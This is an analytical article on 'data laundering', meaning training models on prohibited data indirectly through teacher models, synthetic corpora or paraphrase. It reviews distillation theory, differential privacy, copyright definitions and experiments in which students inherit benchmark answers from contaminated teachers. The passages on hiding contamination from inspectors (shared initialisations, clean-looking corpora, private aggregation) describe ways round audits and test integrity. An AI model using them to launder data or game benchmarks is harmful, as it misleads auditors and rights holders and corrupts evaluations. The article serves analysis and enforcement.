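# Laundering Prohibited Training Data Through Intermediate Models and Synthetic Data

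## How one model learns from another, and what a data rule forbids

Data laundering means gaining the benefit of prohibited data, which a law, licence, contract or agreement bars a developer from training on, while keeping that data out of the final training set. The data usually passes through another model first, but sometimes only through a rewriting step. In the simplest case, one model learns from the prohibited data and a second model learns only from the first model's output. The second model's developer can then truthfully say that the prohibited data was never in the training set. The significance of that claim depends on how much the second model learns from the first and on the purpose of the rule prohibiting the data.

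### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, step by step, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes pretraining as consisting of this task and puts modern datasets at trillions of tokens. The training calculation treats a sentence the same way whether a novelist or another model wrote it.

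Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model that has already been trained. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and usual form, though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They wanted a smaller model because running a very large one, or averaging many, takes a lot of computation. Their central observation was that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier looking at a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two contains information about BMWs that the label alone doesn't.

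Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote the loss out for words. Their systems translated, so each prediction also depended on a foreign sentence; without that term, the loss for a plain language model is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k\in V}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}\{y_j=k\}+\alpha\,q(k\mid y_{<j})\Big]\log p_\theta(k\mid y_{<j})$$

Here $y_j$ is the token at position $j$ in a training text of $J$ tokens, $y_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $k$ runs over the vocabulary $V$. The student, with parameters $\theta$, gives token $k$ the probability $p_\theta$. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, gives it $q$. The term $\mathbb{1}\{y_j=k\}$ is 1 for the actual token in the text and 0 for all others. The weight $\alpha$ sets the mix of the text's tokens and the teacher's probabilities as training targets. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary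 next-token training, and at $\alpha=1$ the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

Suppose a training text follows "the usual treatment is" with "aspirin". Ordinary training raises the probability of "aspirin" and lowers that of every other word. A teacher that gives "aspirin" 55%, "ibuprofen" 30% and "gravel" almost nothing provides much more information at the same position. It may have learned the 30% from a document that the student will never see.

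Hinton and colleagues added one refinement. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and dividing all the logits by a "temperature" $T$ above 1 flattens the result, so that the very small probabilities become large enough to learn from. At high temperatures the method amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly. (Kim and Rush tried three temperatures for translation and did best at $T=1$, which is why the formula has no $T$ in it.)

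One small experiment in the 2015 paper resembles a laundering case. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher on all 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then distilled it into a smaller network using the same images with every 3 removed. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, about 87%. Most of its mistakes came from one badly set parameter, a learned bias against answering "3", and raising that parameter increased its accuracy on 3s to 98.6%. The experimenters chose the correction that gave the best score on the test set itself, so the second figure, unlike the first, is slightly inflated. The student must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits, such as a 2 that resembles a 3. Labels alone would have carried almost none of this information, since the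 teacher nearly always labels a 2 as a 2.

But a student's developer often has only text, because a commercial model's interface may not return the probabilities behind its sentences. Kim and Rush also trained students on text alone, though for a different reason. Matching the teacher over whole sentences would have required a sum over an exponential number of possible sentences. Instead, they trained a teacher and had it translate the entire training set using beam search, which carries forward a handful of promising partial sentences. They kept the best output for each sentence and trained the student on those outputs with the ordinary loss. The single best sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in the German experiments and 2.3% in the Thai ones, yet on the larger of the two tasks a much smaller student roughly matched its teacher. Kim and Rush also observe that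 one could sample sentences from the teacher instead, which gives an estimate of the full sentence-level loss. Text can therefore also train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, but the training signal is noisier and more text is needed.

They describe the third step as identical to normal training on a new dataset. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, accordingly classes the method as data augmentation, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, classes it as "offline" distillation because the teacher writes everything beforehand. This makes a data rule harder to enforce. Distillation from probabilities requires running the teacher during the process or storing its scores, whereas distillation from text leaves a text file and a training log that looks like any other model's.

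### Three routes

In the first route, a teacher is trained on the prohibited data and then distilled into a student using other, permitted text. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) did this deliberately in *Data Laundering*. They trained teachers on the test questions of two benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Redux, which are off limits for training because a score on memorised questions is meaningless. They then distilled those teachers into fresh students on unrelated exam questions, using the same two-part loss as above, with one part for the correct answers to the permitted questions and one for the teacher's logits. The students were never trained on a benchmark question but still scored well above chance on the benchmarks. Mansurov and colleagues name the stages after those of money laundering (placement, layering, integration), but they stress that researchers can do the same thing by accident if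 they distil from a teacher without knowing what it was trained on.

On the second route, the teacher also writes the text. Synthetic data is data produced by a model rather than recorded from people or the world. A generator is any model that a developer uses to write, rewrite, caption, label or grade training data. The student's developer may never use the generator, because the corpus may already be on a public website under an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues came across such datasets, written by models trained on unlicensed text, while collecting eight terabytes of openly licensed material. They found it unsettled whether anyone can validly put an open licence on such output, and left out text written by language models. Their corpus still involved a generator, because they used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe more than 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos.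 A transcript stays close to its recording, so the concern is slight, but a strict enough rule would still raise the question of what Whisper was trained on.

The third route rewrites the prohibited documents themselves. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who turns protected texts into surrogates with the same meaning but different wording, trains on the surrogates, and later claims never to have used the originals. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4o rewrote Wikipedia articles "in a lyrical style". Unlike in the first two routes, the prohibited content enters the generator as a prompt and may never have been in its training data. An auditor who listed every model behind the student, and every dataset behind those models, could therefore find nothing wrong unless the list also covered what people fed into the generator. The rewriting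 can also be done without a language model, by human paraphrase or by machine translation into another language and back.

Mansurov's group and Li's group use "data laundering" for different routes, and the term fits both. "License laundering", which Kandpal and colleagues also discuss, is a separate problem in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence that the rights holder never gave. It need not involve a model.

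### Two prohibitions

A rule can forbid using the teacher model's training data or using the teacher's own outputs. People confuse these two kinds of rule, partly because complaints under either one lead to the same demand, that the student model should not exist.

The Everalbum case is an example of the first. The company took photographs that people had uploaded to its consumer app, Ever, and used them to develop facial recognition for sale to businesses. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the company had deceived users and sought the destruction of the resulting models, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) write that the settlement covers any model "developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information. Earlier settlements had let companies give up the data and keep the algorithms, a practice FTC commissioner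 Rohit Chopra was glad to see end. Haislmaier and Sudentas thought the order was the first of its kind, but Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* cites a similar 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are an example of the second prohibition. They bar customers from "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", even though they assign ownership of the output to the customer. OpenAI has a similar clause for businesses, subject to a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *K12 Terms* restrict access instead, forbidding customers to use the service to train competing models. Most of the accusations American developers made against Chinese ones in 2025 and 2026 involve this second prohibition.

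Restrictions on a teacher model's outputs can be entirely independent of restrictions on its training data. A contract may restrict the use of outputs from a teacher trained only on public-domain books, while text from a teacher trained on stolen medical records may be available under the most permissive licence. So proof that a student model copied a particular teacher settles a complaint about outputs but doesn't show what the teacher was trained on. Proof that the student reproduces a protected novel doesn't show whether it learned the text through another model, or which one.

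The grounds for the first prohibition vary, and they affect what would count as a violation:

- **Licence.** A rights holder permits some uses and withholds others, as with Creative Commons licences that exclude commercial use.
- **Copyright.** Much of the web is under copyright by default, and Kandpal and colleagues note numerous lawsuits over its use in training. Copyright protects expression more than facts, so a student that picked up the facts in a book and none of its sentences is a harder case than one that can recite it.
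- **Privacy.** The law protects a person, and a single surviving record may be one too many.
- **Hazard.** A government or developer may want no model to acquire some capability, such as help with biological weapons. No individual record matters here. If the student can do what the documents taught, the rule has failed, even if not one sentence of them can be recovered.
- **Agreement between states.** Two governments could promise each other not to train on certain material, and each would then have to check models whose training data it probably could not inspect.

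### The direct and the lineage reading

Each of these rules can be read in two ways. The direct reading considers only what was in the model's own training set, while the lineage reading also considers the model's teachers and generators, and traces the sources of all of these in turn.

Some existing rules clearly take the second course. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* is a private scheme for generative models built on licensed, open, public-domain or developer-owned data. Third-party models must meet its data requirements, "as must any models used to generate any synthetic data you use". Because those requirements include this clause, it applies at each step back, so a generator trained on the output of a generator that fails the requirements also fails them.

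The FTC orders are less clear. The Cambridge Analytica order, as Digiday quotes it, extends to work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, which is close to a lineage rule. Under the newer wording, one can argue either way about whether a student model trained only on an offending model's outputs was "developed in part using" the photographs. The older wording seems to cover more.

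A contract about outputs can also depend on a model's lineage. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, as modified in April 2026 (Gemma 4 has its own licence), define a "Model Derivative" to include any model trained on Gemma's synthetic outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. The outputs themselves are expressly not derivatives. Because the definition depends on the purpose of the training, a developer who used Gemma's text as filler, without meaning to imitate Gemma, could argue that the resulting model is not a derivative. Legislators who draft laws requiring developers to disclose training data face the same choice of wording.

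### A chain of three models

Suppose model A is trained on a prohibited corpus D together with permitted text. D is one gigabyte of text, or roughly 250 million tokens of English, which is too little on its own for a capable model. A then generates 10 billion tokens, which make up 10% of the 100 billion tokens used to train model B. B generates 2 billion tokens, which make up 0.2% of the trillion tokens used to train model C. Kandpal and colleagues also used a trillion tokens for the smaller of their two training runs. No one puts any part of D into the training set of B or C.

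| Model | D prohibited: direct reading | D prohibited: lineage reading | A's outputs prohibited: direct reading | A's outputs prohibited: lineage reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | breach | breach | no breach | no breach |
| B | no breach | breach | breach | breach |
| C | no breach | breach | no breach | breach |

Training C does not break the rule on either direct reading, and C's developer may be innocent. If a contract prohibits training on A's outputs, the developer may never have agreed to it. If the prohibition is on D, the developer may never have heard of D.

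Multiplying the shares (10% of 0.2%, or 0.02%) doesn't show how contaminated C is, because it assumes that B's writing is an even blend of everything B learned from. B's 2 billion tokens could be entirely about D's subject or avoid it altogether. Similarly, A's 10 billion tokens are about forty times as long as D, so A could have covered the same material repeatedly or left most of it out. Even a share of zero doesn't rule out learning, since Hinton's student learned to recognize 3s from a training set that contained none.

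## What theory says can pass through a teacher

Information theory has a better measure than token shares of how much of D reaches B or C, called mutual information. $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. Let S be the synthetic corpus that A writes for B. If every step from D to A to S to B depends on D only through the step before it, then

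$$I(D;B)\le I(D;S)\le I(D;A)$$

By the data processing inequality, nothing B's developer does to S can give B more information about D than S contains, unless the developer brings in another source.

An inspector may care more about the version of this result that applies to decisions. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) states that adding noise to an experiment can't lower the risk (the expected loss from mistakes) of a person who acts on the result. Training B on S counts as adding noise. So for any question about D, the best possible test of B does no better than the best possible test of S. An inspector who has to choose should normally ask for the synthetic corpus before the model.

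### A ceiling too high to matter

With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits, so A's 10 billion tokens can carry at most about $1.7\times10^{11}$ bits. That is about twenty times the size of D, which is one gigabyte, or $8\times10^{9}$ bits. The 2 billion tokens that B writes for C could hold D four times over. Real text carries far fewer than 16.6 bits per token because most words are fairly predictable, and some of the information it does carry comes from random sampling and is unrelated to D. But if S carried only one bit about D per token, it could still hold all of D.

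Theory also sets no useful minimum on how much information passes through. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar inequality for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample pins down an unknown quantity. A synthetic sample contributes at most as much information as the original did, and it can contribute none, for example when a generator ignores its input and always draws from the same bell curve. The paper adds that recovering the information generally requires knowing how the synthetic data depends on the original. An inspector who receives S with no account of how A produced it lacks that knowledge.

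A student could also become more capable in D's subject than the number of bits it receives about D would suggest, by working out things that D only implied. The inequality doesn't account for this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows every consequence of the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to explain why the inequality seems to imply that synthetic data is worthless, when in practice it improves models. Its example is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of a game and a training algorithm. Both are short to describe, so by the classical measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

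### Side information and shared starting points

The inequality also needs a closed chain. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes this its main point: the limit binds only if the procedure has no side information about the source. Model B breaks the condition at once, since 90% of its training text came from elsewhere. If $W$ is that permitted text, the limit becomes

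$$I(D;B)\le I(D;S,W)=I(D;W)+I(D;S\mid W)$$

The first term on the right is how much B could have learned about D without a teacher. If D is a set of medical textbooks and $W$ includes half the medical web, that term may be large. B's knowledge of the subject is then weak evidence of laundering, and an inspector has to look for things B could not have learned from $W$.

A subtler kind of side information arises when A and B share an initialisation, the parameter values from which training starts. Call these values $\theta_0$. They influenced A and therefore S, and they also enter B directly, so S is no longer the only connection between the two models. If someone fixed $\theta_0$ without reference to D, and S is B's only other source, the correct limit is

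$$I(D;B)\le I(D;S,\theta_0)=I(D;S\mid\theta_0)$$

which can exceed $I(D;S)$. Let D be one secret bit and $\theta_0$ a coin flip, and let A write 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who reads S alone has a fair coin flip in front of them and learns nothing, so $I(D;S)=0$. But B starts from $\theta_0$ and can recover D exactly. S carries information that only B, or someone else who holds $\theta_0$, can use.

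Ordinary training has no such code built into it, but one theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a student that shares its teacher's initialisation moves towards the teacher even when trained on unrelated data. The inspector who asked for S should therefore ask for the initialisation too. Finzi and colleagues describe a computational version of the same difficulty, in which no feasible test can distinguish a strong pseudorandom generator's output from true randomness without the seed. They are writing about cryptography, not initialisations, but the comparison suggests that a corpus could in principle contain plenty of information about D and still look clean to every test an inspector could feasibly run.

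### Differential privacy

No one can measure $I(D;S)$ for a real corpus. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, avoids the need to, because it limits what A can absorb from any one record in the first place. Let $M$ be a training algorithm with some randomness in it. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $R$ of possible resulting models,

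$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but usually requires developers to add more noise.

The guarantee survives post-processing, meaning that anything computed from A's parameters satisfies the same inequality with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. This is because, for any set of possible B models, the A models that would lead to them also form a set, and the definition already covers every set of A models. If the later steps involve chance, the same argument works for each possible random outcome. So the guarantee extends to S, B and C, provided that the record doesn't come in again by another route, such as B's permitted text.

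This gives a hard limit on membership inference, the statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Let $R$ be the set of models for which a test answers "yes". If the record was in D, the chance of a yes is the test's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the chance of a yes is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting both into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

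At $\varepsilon=1$, with a negligible $\delta$ and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is at most 2.7%. Answering yes at random 1% of the time would give a true positive rate of 1%. A positive result is also weak evidence. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the developer used the record should raise that estimate to at most 73%. Because of post-processing, the same limit applies to any test of B or C, including one that reads every parameter.

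The definition extends to more than one record by applying it repeatedly, swapping one record each time. After $k$ swaps the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the allowance is $\delta\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$. This guarantee, called group privacy, weakens very fast as $k$ grows. At $\varepsilon=1$, five records already give a factor of 148, so at a 1% false positive rate the limit on true positives is above 100% and excludes nothing. For a million records the factor has over 434,000 digits. To get $\varepsilon=1$ for the million taken together, a developer would need $\varepsilon=0.000001$ for each, and A could then learn hardly anything from them.

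This is intended, since the method is designed to let people learn what a population has in common without exposing anyone in it. But a rule against training on D may be meant to protect individual records or to keep a model from learning what the records have in common. For a privacy rule, a guarantee for each person's record comes close to the law's aim, provided that all the records from one person count as a single unit. For a rule about hazardous knowledge, the guarantee is nearly irrelevant, because a model can learn a procedure from a thousand documents that all describe it, even if each document is protected.

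### PATE, or teaching the lesson without the records

Papernot and his co-authors built a teacher-student system around this distinction. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, call it PATE, for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It works like this:

1. Split the private data into $n$ parts with no overlap and train a separate teacher on each.
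2. Take a public, unlabelled input $x$ and let every teacher vote on its label. Let $n_j(x)$ be the number of votes for label $j$.
3. Add random noise to each count and release only the winner:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\{n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)\}$$

4. Train a student on public inputs, some of them with these noisy labels, and publish only the student.

$\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is random noise with a typical size of $1/\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ means more noise. Each private record is in only one teacher's part of the data, so changing it can switch at most one vote, and the noise helps mask that difference. The privacy loss stops growing once the student has the fixed number of labels it needs, however many queries the public later makes.

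Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Hinton's group used. The teachers averaged 83.86% accuracy individually, but their noisy vote was right 93.18% of the time. A student with 9,000 unlabelled images and 100 noisy labels reached 98.00%, against 99.18% for a model trained on all the private data without privacy protection. The student's privacy guarantee was $\varepsilon=2.04$ with $\delta=10^{-5}$, while a simpler calculation for the same 100 labels gives $\varepsilon=5.80$. The lower figure comes from the images on which the teachers agree overwhelmingly, where changing one vote would almost never alter the winner, so the label adds very little to $\varepsilon$. On SVHN, a harder set of house-number photographs, the student needed 1,000 labels to reach 90.66% (92.80% without protection), and $\varepsilon$ rose to 8.19.

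The MNIST student received only a hundred labels from the private images, each with ten possible values. Together they carry at most 332 bits, about 42 bytes, yet they were enough for it to learn to classify digits. The student also learned much of what digits look like from the unlabelled images, and anyone who can read could have written the labels. Still, the experiment shows that the usefulness of information depends little on how many bits it contains.

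The privacy guarantee that protects patients and users also makes an inspector's job harder. Suppose a developer ran PATE on data that a licence barred from training. At $\varepsilon=2.04$ and a 1% false positive rate, no test for a single image could catch more than about 7.7% of the images used, even with full access to the student's parameters. The student would still have learned almost all of the general patterns in the data. At $\varepsilon=8.19$, the proof limits detection only at false positive rates below about 0.03%. At 1% it doesn't rule out a successful test, though a test might still fail. Ordinary distillation has no such proof, so how well it hides records has to be measured.

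Group privacy guarantees weaken as the number of records grows, so they can't prevent an inspector from combining weak evidence from thousands of records. The inspector might then show that a model learned from the dataset as a whole, even without being able to confidently identify any single item it learned from.

### When is an output free of a source?

Copyright asks a narrower question than privacy does: whether a model reproduces a work's expression. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, tried to capture this with near access-freeness. For each protected work $c$, choose a "safe" model that had no access to $c$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every such $c$, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

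$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\cdot \mathrm{safe}_c(y\mid x)$$

If the safe model would produce a near-copy of $c$ by accident with probability $2^{-100}$, then a model with $k=10$ does so with probability at most $2^{-90}$. The definition covers only outputs, so a model could store its whole training set in its parameters and still qualify, as long as it never output any of it. Differential privacy rules out such storage.

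Their basic construction splits the data in two so that each protected work falls in only one half, then trains a model on each half. A combined model gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised poem half the time and the same harmless text otherwise. Each poem has probability zero under the other model, so the smaller value is zero and the combined model outputs only the harmless text.

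Every laundered model satisfies the definition if it is applied naively. The obvious safe model is one trained on the same data with $c$ deleted. B's training set never contained $c$, so deleting it changes nothing, B serves as its own safe model, and $k=0$. Vyas and colleagues do require the omission of all data that shares the protected content, which would include A's paraphrases of $c$, but someone would first have to find those paraphrases.

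Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that near access-freeness can fail even without a teacher in between. In one proof, a training algorithm files each work under a description of its unprotected ideas. Given the description of $c$, the model from the half that contains $c$ returns it with certainty. The model from the other half finds nothing on file and falls back on ordinary generation, where every text, $c$ included, has some tiny probability. So $c$ is the only output to which both models give any probability at all, and after rescaling its probability is 1. The theorem survives on a technicality, because $k$ varies with the prompt and is enormous for this one. A second proof keeps $k$ small for every prompt and has the model leak a little of its training data each time, until a patient user has reconstructed all of it. These are contrived algorithms, but Cohen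 also reports an attack on image models, by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, in which repeated sampling raised the rate of infringing outputs from 0.40% to 13.64% with an ordinary caption as the prompt. (The defence they attacked differed somewhat from the published one.)

The legal objections are at least as serious. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that it is no defence that you would have copied the work from somewhere else, and Cohen quotes them in agreement. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that near access-freeness and differential privacy are each both too strict and too lenient as tests of infringement. They are too strict because the law lets authors take facts and ideas, write parodies and make other fair uses. Giving the safe model access to $c$ would let it write a parody of $c$, but $p$ must also stay close to the safe models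 for other works, which may never have had access to $c$ and would then give the parody almost no probability.

The leniency is the laundering problem in another form. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Elkin-Koren and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the portraits. Its output could infringe the copyright in the photograph even though the model never had access to the photograph, and even if the portraits were fair use. In the chain from D to B, the photograph corresponds to D, Warhol to model A, and the model trained on his portraits to B.

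Cohen's own proposal accounts for derivatives directly, using a graph with an arrow from $c$ to every work that stems from it in a sense relevant to copyright. "Scrubbing" a dataset of $c$ removes all of those works. The definition then compares a user of the real model with the same user in a "clean room", where the developer trained the model on scrubbed data. A user is $\beta$-blameless if, for each work $c$, they have at most a $\beta$ chance in the clean room of producing something substantially similar to $c$, or to any other protected work outside the data. Training is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has at most a $\kappa$ chance of copying any protected work with the real model.

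He proves that differentially private training meets this definition when no more than one item in the dataset stems from any given copyrighted work, a condition he calls "golden". If the dataset gives access to $N$ copyrighted works, the guarantee holds for

$$\kappa\ge(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\,\beta+N\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=5$, $N=200{,}000$ and $\delta=0$, a user who would accept a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about 3 in a billion. Cohen's worked example puts it at one in a million, but the formula is stricter. He guesses that a conscientious person could manage somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, so even a user who tolerates this much risk needs a $\beta$ near the strict end of that range. Nobody, including the user, can check a user's $\beta$, and Cohen admits that he has no good answer when asked why he thinks people can avoid unconscious copying at all. Golden datasets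 are also expensive. He thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible, but calls one for pretraining a large model "hopeless".

Synthetic text makes the golden condition even harder to meet, because someone has to decide which works each text stems from. If everything A writes stems from every work in D, then B's corpus immediately fails the condition, and removing everything that stems from one novel would mean discarding all 10 billion tokens. If only the passages that resemble the novel stem from it, then someone has to find them, and the graph of which works stem from which encodes legal judgments that no program can compute. Treating the whole chain as a single training algorithm, with D as its input and B as its output, avoids this problem. If D is golden, A's training was differentially private and B's permitted text contains nothing that stems from D, then Cohen's guarantee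 extends to B by post-processing, and nobody has to classify the synthetic text. But only someone who knows that B was derived from D through A can analyze the chain this way.

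## Experiments on how much capability passes to the student

Theory gives no useful bound on what ordinary distillation passes on, so researchers have to measure it. Benchmarks are a convenient place to start because the prohibited data is a short list of questions with known answers, and the score a model would get by guessing is easy to calculate.

### An answer key passed through medical questions

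In their main data laundering experiment, Mansurov and colleagues used BERT, a text-classifying model from 2018, with two layers instead of the usual twelve. They trained a teacher on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, until it answered 95.45% of them correctly. They then trained a new two-layer student on 20,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Other runs used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam-style test, as the prohibited benchmark, or RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, as the permitted data.

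In the student's two-part loss, $\alpha$ is again the weight on the teacher's part, which here is the distance between the student's logits and the teacher's (in most runs the mean squared difference). At $\alpha=1$ the student was trained only to match the teacher's logits, and the correct medical answers were not used. It averaged 73.94% on GPQA over three runs, with a best single run of 74.75%. The paper lists GPT-4o at 50.60% and OpenAI's o1 at 77.30%. With RACE as the permitted data, the student averaged 69.16% on GPQA. On MMLU-Redux it averaged 62.31% with the medical data and 47.14% with RACE.

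The control is the same student with the teacher weight $\alpha$ set to 0. It scored 25.76%, about the same as guessing. Raising $\alpha$ to only 0.1 increased the score to 48.48%.

The student's GPQA score measures how much of the teacher's knowledge of the test answers it picked up, not its reasoning ability. A two-layer BERT that scores at chance on GPQA when trained without the teacher did not learn quantum mechanics from medical questions, and it would presumably score about 25% on new questions of the same difficulty.

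Capability passed to the student even when the permitted questions and answers made little sense. When Mansurov and colleagues replaced MedMCQA's answer options with random characters, the student still scored 56.57% on GPQA. With the questions scrambled too, it scored 48.99%. Replacing every question and answer with one repeated letter lowered the score to 28.65%. The paper counts this as a leak, but on a test of 198 questions it is hard to distinguish from chance. A likely explanation for the higher scores is that teacher and student started from the same pretrained BERT weights. A two-layer student did worse with a full twelve-layer teacher, scoring 59.39%, which fits this explanation, though the training settings also differed.

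They also ran a longer chain in which each student taught the next. When every student copied only its teacher, GPQA accuracy fell from 74.75% for the first student to 72.22% for the fifth. At $\alpha=0.6$, with the correct medical answers making up the rest of the loss, it fell from 70.71% to 54.04%. Clean training data therefore reduces the contamination, but slowly. The fifth student still scored about twice what guessing would give.

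The evidence from newer models is weaker. A twelve-layer GPT-2 student reached 50.34%, and a LLaMA student with 3 billion parameters reached 39.39%. The results include no LLaMA model of that size trained without a contaminated teacher, so the teacher's contribution to the 39.39% is unknown.

### When the student can learn the task honestly

Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, arguing that distillation can generally be used to clean test data out of a model. Across eight classification benchmarks, students of a contaminated teacher showed consistently less score inflation than models trained directly on the test set, and the students' inflation was statistically insignificant in all but two cases.

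An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, has more on the design. For each benchmark, Luo's group trained one clean teacher and one contaminated teacher, both from the standard BERT. They distilled each into DistilBERT, a smaller pretrained model, using the benchmark's own clean training set. The laundering effect is the difference between the two students. On a benchmark of tweet sentiment, direct contamination added 25.66 points and laundering added 3.25. (The summary's numbers deserve some caution, since it marks five of the laundering gains as significant where the paper's abstract has two.)

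Luo's students had a competent starting model and thousands of uncontaminated examples of the tested task, so a contaminated teacher could add only a little. Mansurov's student, by contrast, started with no useful knowledge of GPQA and gained none from its permitted data, so practically all its correct answers came from the teacher.

Luo and colleagues tested this kind of explanation. On two benchmarks where laundering had been negligible, they made the training data progressively less similar to the test data. Laundering became more significant as the gap widened. A developer creates such a gap by removing a subject from a student's data and then training the student with a teacher that was trained on the subject. The exceptional cases in Luo's study may therefore be more relevant to data rules.

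In Mansurov's results, MedMCQA passed on more capability than RACE did, although it is closer to GPQA: 47 pairs of MedMCQA and GPQA questions cleared a similarity threshold, compared with only 2 pairs for RACE. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two can both hold. Permitted data close to the prohibited subject gives the teacher more chances to pass on what it learned from the prohibited data. It also lets the student learn the same thing from the permitted data itself, which shrinks the difference that a contaminated teacher makes. A two-layer BERT gets the first effect without much of the second because it learns so little from the correct answers.

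Luo and colleagues also found that laundering and direct contamination had only weakly correlated effects on individual test questions. An inspector who knows which questions a directly contaminated model tends to get right therefore can't assume that the same questions will reveal a laundered model.

The reassuring result does not extend to every task. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) found that, among models that rank search results, students of contaminated teachers often matched or beat models with ordinary training. In one setting, the student scored more than 10 points higher on nDCG@10, which measures how well a model orders the top ten results, even though it was not trained on any test data.

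### Imitating a style and learning to reason

A teacher that writes text can convey more than a classifier that returns one label per input, but early attempts to exploit this were disappointing. By 2023 several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training imitators with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the imitators' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. On targeted tests, though, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except where the imitation data heavily covered the task. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which was mostly what the crowd workers saw,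 but not its factual accuracy.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. (Whether DeepSeek used other developers' outputs is a separate dispute.) Roughly 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems with the working written out. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model scored 47.0%. Copying the teacher's working therefore worked better than a serious attempt to develop the skill independently, and was probably much cheaper.

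The two results are compatible because DeepSeek's samples covered the tested skill densely and the base models it used were far stronger than those of 2023. Some of the gain may also have come from mathematics that the base models had absorbed in pretraining and learned to use from R1's examples. In that case, the students' scores overstate what R1 passed on. Separating R1's contribution from that of pretraining would take a base model that had never seen the mathematics.

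*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) offers a reason why reasoning might pass to the student more easily than facts. It examines distillation in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and final tuning. A teacher's next-token probabilities are more concentrated in mathematics and instruction-following than in unstructured text. After the first few steps of a calculation there may be only one sensible continuation, whereas an article could go on to mention any of a hundred names. The paper also found that the teacher's top choice is less likely to match the real next token where its probabilities are spread out. The facts a student hasn't learned by mid-training are concentrated in those places, so the teacher helps least with them.

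However, this applies to a teacher's probabilities on existing text. If the teacher instead writes the training text and states an obscure fact correctly a thousand times, the student can learn the fact from that text as it would from any other training data.

### Benchmark knowledge in unrelated text

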